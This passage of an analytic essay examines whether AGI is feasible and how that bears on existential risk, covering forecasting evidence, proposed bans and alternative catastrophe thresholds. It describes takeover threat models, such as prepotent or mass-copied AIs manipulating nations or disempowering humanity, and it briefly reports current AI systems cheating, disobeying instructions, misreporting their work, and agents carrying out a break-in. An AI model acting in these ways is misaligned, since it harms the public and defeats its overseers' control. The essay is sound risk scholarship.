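Progress can double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. It is self-sustaining when AI can keep accelerating it without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. In September, Chan and colleagues wrote that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's later study found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown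 Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's figures show people handing more of the work to AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic produced both figures itself, and neither measures how much faster the research goes. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems that do well on coding benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

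METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues base their extrapolation to mid-2028 on the horizon's doubling time, which was about seven months at first and has been about three months since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach about four working years by mid-2028 if it doubled every three months, or about six working weeks if it doubled every seven. The extrapolation to projects lasting months therefore depends on the faster trend continuing far beyond the range the tasks can measure.

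METR returned to this problem later in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A skeptic may fairly say that this kind of evidence is getting less reliable just as people are drawing bolder conclusions from it.

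Other reasons for doubt are more direct. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Live Science argues that the best models still lack consistent reasoning, long-term planning and reliability outside their training data, and that they may be too expensive to sustain. If so, progress on well-specified tasks could continue for years without producing AGI.

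Some forecasters nevertheless moved their dates sharply after METR's report. In *AI #194*, thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, though thezvi thinks people have changed their estimates too much. The evidence undermines the fourth step of Hattiangadi and colleagues' argument, because AI systems are already contributing to the research that might lead to AGI, but it doesn't justify confidence that AGI will arrive in the next few years. Without the fourth step, P(B) for the next several years could reasonably be 5% or 30%, but calling it "vanishingly slim" requires an argument they have not given.

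A higher P(B) need not mean that current systems are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether the energy used is the larger threat

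The "bad news" half of Hattiangadi and colleagues' article relies on the low estimate from the first half. They expect AI's energy demand to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. They cite a United Nations report that warming could reach 2.8 degrees Celsius by the end of the century, and they argue that emissions must fall by 18% before 2030 for even a slim chance of avoiding climate catastrophe. They see little reason to think anyone will build AGI in time to provide the solution some people hope for.

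The risk from AGI should be compared with the climate risk that AI's energy use adds, which is much smaller than the whole climate risk. Suppose climate change had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and AI's contribution were proportional to its 3% share of energy use. AI would then add 0.3 percentage points. With Carlsmith's conditional risk of 7.9%, AGI would be the smaller threat only if P(B) were below about 4%. Proportional shares may understate the harm if the climate is close to a tipping point, where a small addition could have a large effect. But the assumed 10% chance of existential catastrophe is also generous.

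Hattiangadi and colleagues say that irreversible climate change poses an existential risk, but they do not describe how it would lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The LessWrong post *will agi arrive before the worst climate tipping points* points out that people may fairly soon make the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet inevitable, although the melting would take a very long time. It describes the rise in sea level as serious but not as a near-term existential risk.

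The size of AI's contribution is also uncertain. It depends partly on whether demand for power keeps fossil-fuel plants running or speeds up investment in clean energy, a question the economist Meghan Busse raises in KQED's *Does AI Have to Be Bad News for the Planet?* An LSE article argues that what people use AI for matters as much as the energy it consumes, because AI could help improve energy efficiency or develop clean technology.

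Hattiangadi and colleagues also treat uncertainty about where the climate's tipping points lie as a reason for urgency, but uncertainty about what AGI requires as a reason to dismiss the risk. They could defend the difference by saying that climate forecasts rest on well-understood physics and measured warming, while no comparable science predicts when AGI will arrive. That would justify more confidence in the climate forecasts, but it would not show that the risk from AGI is small. An estimate of AI's emissions also cannot settle which threat is larger.

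## The view that building AGI is a choice

Companies and governments can change the chance that someone builds AGI by what they decide, whereas the arguments so far were only about forecasting that chance. AGI may be feasible and still never exist, because the people who could build it choose not to or because others stop them.

### A conditional risk near one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the clearest case of this kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. If B now stands for building superintelligence, the title puts the conditional risk, P(C|B), close to one but gives no value for P(B).

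If the conditional risk is 95% and we ignore catastrophes from weaker AI, the overall risk is 95% when someone is certain to build superintelligence, but under 5% when a treaty cuts the chance of that to 5%. A reader could therefore accept the book's title and still expect humanity to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares end the book by calling for a worldwide halt, which would make little sense if they thought P(B) was beyond anyone's control. When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, he put the overall risk above 77%. Unlike the title, that estimate includes a forecast of what people will do.

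The title leaves out the qualification about today's methods. If researchers learned to build a superintelligence whose aims they understood and could set, the argument would not apply to it. A halt could therefore reduce the risk both by preventing anyone from building superintelligence while it lasted and by giving researchers time to look for safer methods.

### Whether people can refrain

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She listed technologies that people had held back even though they looked valuable, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules. Grace also pointed out that researchers can refuse to work on dangerous projects,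 and funders can refuse to fund them, without a worldwide ban.

Cappelen and colleagues add the treaty against chemical weapons, the abolition of chattel slavery and the end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster. They also mention nuclear reactors, which became much harder to build after accidents such as Three Mile Island.

These precedents are not equally strong. Airlines could replace airships with airplanes, and cloning a person brings little profit or military power. Two new reactors entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, so the restraint on nuclear power in the United States was not permanent. Cappelen and colleagues also give counterexamples: air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, but nobody has banned cars or polluting devices in general. The precedents show that people can hold back a useful technology for decades,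 but they are weaker evidence about one that promises both enormous profits and military dominance.

The supply of chips gives advocates of a ban a more specific reason for hope. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Cappelen and colleagues discuss monitoring how buyers use these chips, or banning the manufacture of any chip that could train a sufficiently powerful model. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

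Controls on chips can be evaded, however. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Better software also weakens any fixed limit on computation. If it cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, developers would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years.

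### Three challenges to a lasting ban

Cappelen and colleagues want their cultural plateau to protect humanity for thousands of years, so people would have to keep wanting to uphold the ban. They see three obstacles: people do not agree that AI is an existential threat, have strong incentives to build it, and are racing each other to do so.

To illustrate the lack of agreement, they quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". They think accidents could change people's minds, but only if the damage were large, AI were clearly the cause, and engineers had no easy fix.

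The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 only partly meets these conditions. OpenAI's agents carried it out, but it did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Hattiangadi and colleagues blamed OpenAI rather than its agents, and Cappelen and colleagues had predicted that people would be tempted to blame accidents on human error.

Public concern has still grown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction.

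The incentives to build AGI are partly commercial, as in Carlsmith's second premise, and engineers also enjoy making systems more capable. As people come to depend on AI at work and at home, they will find it harder to stop. But some incentives favor a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that powerful people might prohibit more advanced AI to protect their own position. Governments could also let companies keep the profits from existing systems and forbid only stronger ones, although the line between the two would be fuzzy. Banning all machine learning, or even all programming languages, would draw a clearer line but do far more harm.

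The race is a problem even for governments that agree about the danger, because the winner would get the rewards while everyone would share the risk. Grace replied that a race makes sense only if the winner gets something worth having. Suppose a government values winning at 1, mutual restraint at 0 and a catastrophe at −10. If its rival refrains, building is worthwhile only when the conditional risk is below 1/11, or about 9%. The government would therefore build at the 7.9% risk implied by Carlsmith's numbers, but not at the 20% implied by Ord's.

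If the rival is going to build AGI anyway, refraining no longer prevents a catastrophe, and the government may as well try to win as long as a second builder adds little to the risk. At a conditional risk of 20%, both mutual restraint and a race are therefore stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For both to refrain, each must be persuaded that AGI is dangerous and have a way to check that the other has stopped. At a conditional risk near 100%, winning is worth almost nothing, but a government will act on this only if it believes the risk is that high.

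Cappelen and colleagues note that none of the precedents has restrained a technology for a thousand years. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. Supporters of a ban can answer that fifty years might be enough if researchers learn to make superintelligence safe in that time. Humanity's survival would then depend on the researchers' success as well as on the ban.

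### What a ban is worth to a feasibility skeptic

If AGI is impossible, banning it prevents no harm from it and forgoes no benefits. The restrictions themselves could still do harm if officials limited chip sales or stopped useful research that resembled work on AGI. Enforcement could also do harm. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and such a strike could start a war over a machine that could never have worked.

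If AGI might be feasible, a ban works as insurance, because it prevents a catastrophe only if scientific barriers would not have done so anyway. Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity might ban research without knowing that it was bound to fail.

The value of this insurance depends on both kinds of doubt. Suppose a ban halves the chance that someone builds AGI, and the risk from AI without AGI is 1%, as in the first illustration. The table shows how many percentage points the ban takes off the overall risk:

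| Chance of AGI without a ban | Conditional risk 2% | Conditional risk 20% | Conditional risk 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4.8 | 23.5 |

For a feasibility skeptic who gives AGI a 5% chance but shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger, the ban would reduce existential risk by 2.4 percentage points. For a danger skeptic who gives AGI a 50% chance and puts the risk if it is built at 2%, the reduction would be only 0.25 points. The feasibility skeptic may therefore have much more reason to support the ban. Whether the reduction justifies the ban depends on how much harmless research it would stop.

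Doubt about feasibility also affects the race to build AGI. A government that expects AGI research to fail gives up little by signing a treaty, but it has little reason to spend money enforcing one.

### The charge that inevitability serves the companies

Some people object that a ban is futile because someone will build AGI regardless. Critics reply that this claim serves AI companies by making their business decisions look inevitable. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in 2023, writing that the race toward ever larger systems resulted from decisions driven by profit and was not preordained. They were responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and they dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. A critic can therefore insist that building AI is a choice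 without believing that it will lead to AGI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made a version of the argument that these critics distrust, writing that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument is convenient for Anthropic because it supports the company's decision to build AI, but it could still be true, and Anthropic does have rivals. Politicians also talk this way. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

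The claim is also partly self-fulfilling. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to race too. If every developer continues because it expects the others to, P(B) may be high, but it would fall if they could credibly agree to stop. The companies' present conduct is therefore good evidence of what they will do without an agreement, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with one.

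### Proposals to prohibit or delay superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would have no set end date and could last indefinitely if either condition went unmet. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement has no legal force.

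The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The definition of superintelligence changed while Sanders and Casar were preparing their bill. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The 23 September press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead defines superintelligence as exceeding human performance across most domains.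 AGI that only matches people could therefore be legal unless it met a separate test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

Both tests would be hard to apply. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a range of abilities become unacceptable. Mueller's doubts about a single scale of intelligence apply to that decision. The test of whether a system could disempower humanity needs no such scale, but nobody can safely run it.

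The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The deception item, read literally, might cover existing systems. A feasibility skeptic could reasonably see that as a drawback of the bill even if superintelligence never arrives.

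The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold officials would adjust every year. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

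Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass the then Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill in January. But Trump opposes such controls, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. The bill would also bind only the United States, although it would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

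Amodei's calls to "pace" development are much weaker. In September he asked developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed evaluators with continuing access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and global coordination, particularly with China. NDTV Profit describes a possible system of checkpoints in which, once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it was safe before advancing or deploying it. The delay would last until the evidence was good enough, and nothing would be permanently banned.

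These measures are mainly meant to reduce the conditional risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they do. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with him about future methods, but they believe no amount of care makes today's methods safe enough.

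Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second essay, published in November, also revealed a training delay. In the essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment.

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill distrust AI companies' voluntary promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accused all three of taking no meaningful steps to honor them.

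Olle Häggström objects that Anthropic's promise would achieve very little even if the company kept it. He earlier compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI can fully take over its own improvement. The waits would then total 84 days, during which Anthropic's staff and its older models could continue the research.

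## Whether a catastrophe requires AGI

People could still build weaker AI systems if AGI were banned or proved impossible. Neither the ban nor the proof would end the existential risk from AI if those systems could cause an existential catastrophe, either by themselves or through people's use of them, as several researchers think they could.

### Unstoppable without being general

The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could conceivably drive humanity extinct without ever reaching human-level intelligence or general reasoning. They started from the outcome and asked what a system would have to do to take the future out of human hands. They call a system "prepotent" if it meets two conditions:

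- It changes the world at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try.

Critch and Krueger argue that a prepotent system would probably be deadly, because people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation and oxygen, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. A system that transformed the Earth without regard for those limits would likely breach at least one of them. They give no figure for humanity's chance of surviving such a system, because that chance depends on how much care developers take.

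They name three abilities, any of which might make a system prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, meaning that the system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers. The second is replicating so fast that it uses up the Earth's resources before people can respond. They compare this to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host just by getting past its immune system. The third is enough social skill to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Their example is the Holocaust, which one man's words did much to bring about.

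Some of these abilities are at or above the level of AGI. Anyone who doubts that a machine will match people at most tasks will also doubt that it can outdo all the best scientists together. The Holocaust shows that persuasion can be catastrophic, but the persuader had general intelligence and a state to carry out his orders. Replication is the clearest case of a narrow ability, but a virus finds its raw materials inside the host's cells, whereas AI runs on chips from a handful of factories operated by people. The argument shows that a catastrophe does not by definition require general intelligence, but it leaves open how likely a narrower system is to become unstoppable. Critch and Krueger wrote that the systems of 2020 posed no existential risk.

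### Five thresholds

Prepotent AI is one of several thresholds authors use when estimating the risk. "Transformative AI", a term from Open Philanthropy, roughly matches the first of Critch and Krueger's two conditions. The definition of superintelligence below is Bostrom's.

| Threshold | What a system must do | Possible below AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative AI | Change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |
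| APS system | Beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and model what power over people would achieve | Yes |
| Prepotent AI | Transform the world in a way that people cannot stop or reverse | Yes, if Critch and Krueger are right |
| AGI | Match or exceed humans at most or all cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed humans in virtually every field | No |

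Transformative and prepotent AI are defined by their effects, and the other three by their abilities, so the rows do not form a single scale. An AGI that its owners kept switched off would not be transformative, while a collection of specialized programs might transform the economy even if none of them planned ahead.

The choice of threshold matters most to someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible. Suppose that person gives AGI a 1% chance by 2070 but gives APS systems, whose requirements are weaker, a 30% chance. Carlsmith's implied conditional risk of 7.9% is probably too high for these systems, since it averages over stronger ones as well. But even a conditional risk of 2% would give an overall risk of 0.6% from APS systems, whereas multiplying Carlsmith's 7.9% by the 1% chance of AGI gives only 0.08%. Defining B as building an APS system rather than building AGI moves nearly all of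 that 0.6% from the second term of the total-probability formula to the first, without changing the total.

### A collapse built up from smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event with one cause, usually a superintelligence. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips until it has turned everything, including people, into them. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's main scenario is of this second kind, and no single system in it is unstoppable.

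She calls her scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. It takes place in 2040:

1. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs led by the United States and China.
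2. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
3. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilized.
4. Riots follow, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order.
5. AI systems that had made only minor errors start to fail under the new conditions, disrupting healthcare and communications.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

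A society with working institutions might repair the damage from the same cyberattack, but prior weakening could make the damage spread much further. In a simple model, each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1−r) failures in total, counting itself. That is two failures at r = 0.5, ten at r = 0.9, and a hundred at r = 0.99. Several AI applications could each raise r slightly without doing much visible harm, until an ordinary shock spreads everywhere. Kasirzadeh describes such critical thresholds but doesn't estimate how close the real world is to one.

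Her scenario also relies on AI systems capable enough to handle their own maintenance, optimization and even creative development, so displaced workers find no new jobs. A feasibility skeptic could reasonably call such systems close to AGI. Without the mass unemployment, the scenario would still include the propaganda, the surveillance and the cyberattack, but they would affect a less fragile society.

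### Millions of human-level systems

Some people accept that machines may reach human-level intelligence but doubt that they will go far beyond it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that humanity could face an existential threat from "supernumerosity" instead of superintelligence. They imagine a scenario in which millions of human-level AIs control large parts of the economy and of weapons systems, and strategic competition between these AIs and humans ends in destruction.

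Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy, makes a similar case in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues that a population of AIs about as large as humanity, with human-like skills and the aim of disempowering people, would be a "civilization-level problem". By "defeat", he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

The numbers are plausible because developers can copy software. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at ten times human speed, running 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do as much thinking as 42 million full-time workers. Five million copies at a hundred times human speed would match 2.1 billion. Amodei adds that the physical world may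 slow the copies down, so these figures apply more to writing software or planning a campaign than to building a factory.

A takeover would require much more than a large population. The copies would need a shared aim, and Cappelen and colleagues simply assume that people have already put them in charge of weapons. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than people do because they would have the same training. They would also have the same weaknesses, so a defense that worked against one might work against all.

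If these arguments succeed, they lower the threshold for catastrophe from superintelligence to AGI, but no further. They work against a critic who expects human-level machines but thinks only more capable ones would be dangerous, not against someone who denies that human-level machines are feasible.

### Whether harms from weaker systems count

A skeptic may accept that weaker systems could do great harm and still deny that this is a risk from AI. On this view, if terrorists use a model to design a pathogen, the terrorists are to blame, and if a faulty trading program crashes the markets, the bank and its regulators have failed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes three things as AI risks: misuse by people, misalignment of the systems' goals, and systemic effects that nobody intended. It includes misuse even though the system may then be working as its designers meant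 it to.

Cappelen and colleagues allow that a catastrophe might be better blamed on something other than AI if a fairly weak AI gave only marginal help to an already powerful terrorist group, but they think little depends on this classification. The relevant quantity for estimating risk is the difference AI makes. If a group has a 0.1% chance of ending civilization without AI and a 0.3% chance with it, AI adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, whether we blame the AI or the group. The classification does matter for choosing a remedy, because making a system obedient is different from giving it good goals, and an obedient system will serve a murderer.

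The more serious objection is that harms from weaker systems are rarely existential. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. One of their examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. They note that, according to earlier research, a collapse from which civilization never recovers is extremely unlikely.

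Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why extinction requires a separate argument. People live in many places and circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to show that attempts to stop the disaster, survive it, adapt and recover would all fail, and evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the others.

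Kasirzadeh anticipated a version of this objection, that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, and pointed to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. Her scenario therefore makes a better case for a catastrophe than for an existential one.

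Permanent disempowerment is different because it can begin without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand more and more decisions to AI until they could not realistically take them back. They also argue that a system can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if it operates on a large enough scale or makes important enough decisions. A skeptic can answer that people keep some bargaining power as long as machines depend on them, so a complete and permanent loss of control would seem to require machines that can do nearly everything.

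This answer is less convincing when the catastrophe is a dictatorship. Grey and Segerie include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the possible existential catastrophes. Dictators have always depended on informers, police and soldiers, any of whom may change sides. Surveillance programs and autonomous weapons could replace many of these people without being generally intelligent. It is doubtful that such a regime would last forever, but AI would close off one of the usual ways regimes fall. A skeptic therefore has good reason to assign weaker systems a much lower conditional risk than AGI, but not a risk of zero.

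### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument has a deeper problem with its threshold. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

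The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which implies that a highly intelligent machine could care only about paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that each is true in a different sense of "intelligence". The first concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, at their level or above. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

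Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout does not repair the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals, find them unethical and change them, and a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is the weak one. Programs such as AlphaGo already play far better than any human, and they are harmless because they have no information about anything outside the game. To threaten humanity, a Go program would have to take account of facts beyond the board, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason this broadly would not also consider whether winning at Go matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order,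 with a general, who may decide that the battle is not worth winning.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that considers changing its goal needs a standard for comparing the alternatives, and the one it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer would evaluate a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it would produce more paperclips, which it usually would not. The machine might switch in special cases, such as when a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did.

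Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to accept it. A more intelligent machine can consider more claims, but it should accept fewer false ones, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose a Go program uses "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins". It can consider the claim that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, and will correctly reject it.

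This answers Müller and Cannon's main question. The program considers things beyond the board only if they affect its chance of winning, and ethics does not, so the limit on what it considers is not arbitrary. But Häggström assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his defense somewhat circular.

Häggström's larger concession is that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is skeptical of this combination of assumptions, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, but he does not rule it out. Even if it holds, it would not guarantee safety, since the true morality might favor replacing people with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

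Häggström concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose the risk would be 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. Giving the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true lowers the risk to 7%. Lowering it to 1% would require 90% confidence in the Tall Order, which combines three disputed philosophical views.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the second premise on biological grounds. It argues that natural selection shaped perception, learning and reasoning to help organisms survive and flourish, so intelligence always comes with values, and scenarios like the paperclip maximizer are highly unrealistic. Even if this is true of animals, it offers little reassurance, because an animal can have values and still be dangerous to others, as a tiger is to its prey.

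*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better objection. It accuses writers of defending the modest claim that high intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, then relying on a stronger one that makes hostile AI seem likely. The gap between these claims resembles the one between what is possible in principle and what people will build. Someone skeptical of the danger can accept the orthogonality thesis and still think developers will rarely produce a machine with murderous goals.

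Müller and Cannon's argument, however, does not help a feasibility skeptic. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this may be a catastrophic risk. On their account, a machine would need general intelligence to recognize that its goal is monstrous. So if engineers can build powerful instrumental systems but never general ones, the dangerous systems could still exist, and none of them would be able to reconsider its goal.

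### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026, four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and data science claimed that AGI already exists. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), called the evidence clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their qualifier, "by reasonable standards".

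Their standard is weaker than many others. Duraisamy (2026), who argues in a blog post that a "jagged" or "operational" AGI is already here, summarizes it as requiring breadth and depth but not perfection or universality. On this view, machines can count as generally intelligent without being good at everything, since people do.

*The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, in Tech Policy Press, objects that the claim depends on functionalism, the theory that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. The article argues that language models produce the evidence of thought without thinking. Van Rooij and colleagues, who predicted "decoys" that look human-like only in casual tests, could say the same of these systems. The dispute matters much less for the risk than for the philosophy of mind, because a cyberattack does the same damage whether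 or not the program behind it thinks.

If Chen and colleagues are right, P(B) is 1 under their definition, and the conditional risk equals the overall risk. "If AGI is built" is then true of every future, so it doesn't help distinguish safe futures from catastrophic ones. A useful condition would have to refer to a more capable system.

Changing the definition of AGI partway through an argument can make the risk look too high or too low. Combining Ord's implied conditional risk of about 20% with a P(B) of 1, taken from Chen and colleagues' weaker definition, gives twice Ord's own estimate of the overall risk. The opposite mistake is to conclude that the warnings were wrong because AGI, by the weaker definition, arrived by February 2026 and humanity is still here. The people who gave those warnings mostly had stronger systems in mind. Both mistakes use one word for two levels of ability, which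 is the kind of error Müller and Cannon alleged.

No stronger threshold is ideal. Testers can check for a threshold based on abilities before a system does any harm, but those abilities may have little to do with danger. For example, a system might pass every examination but be unable to run a shop. A threshold based on effects, such as prepotence, is directly connected to danger, but nobody can confirm that a system is unstoppable until people have tried and failed to stop it. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system is a reasonable compromise, because testers can measure hacking, persuasion and planning in advance, and these abilities are directly relevant to power. A feasibility skeptic who wants to show that the risk is low should estimate the chance that such systems will be built.

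### Risks from the attempt

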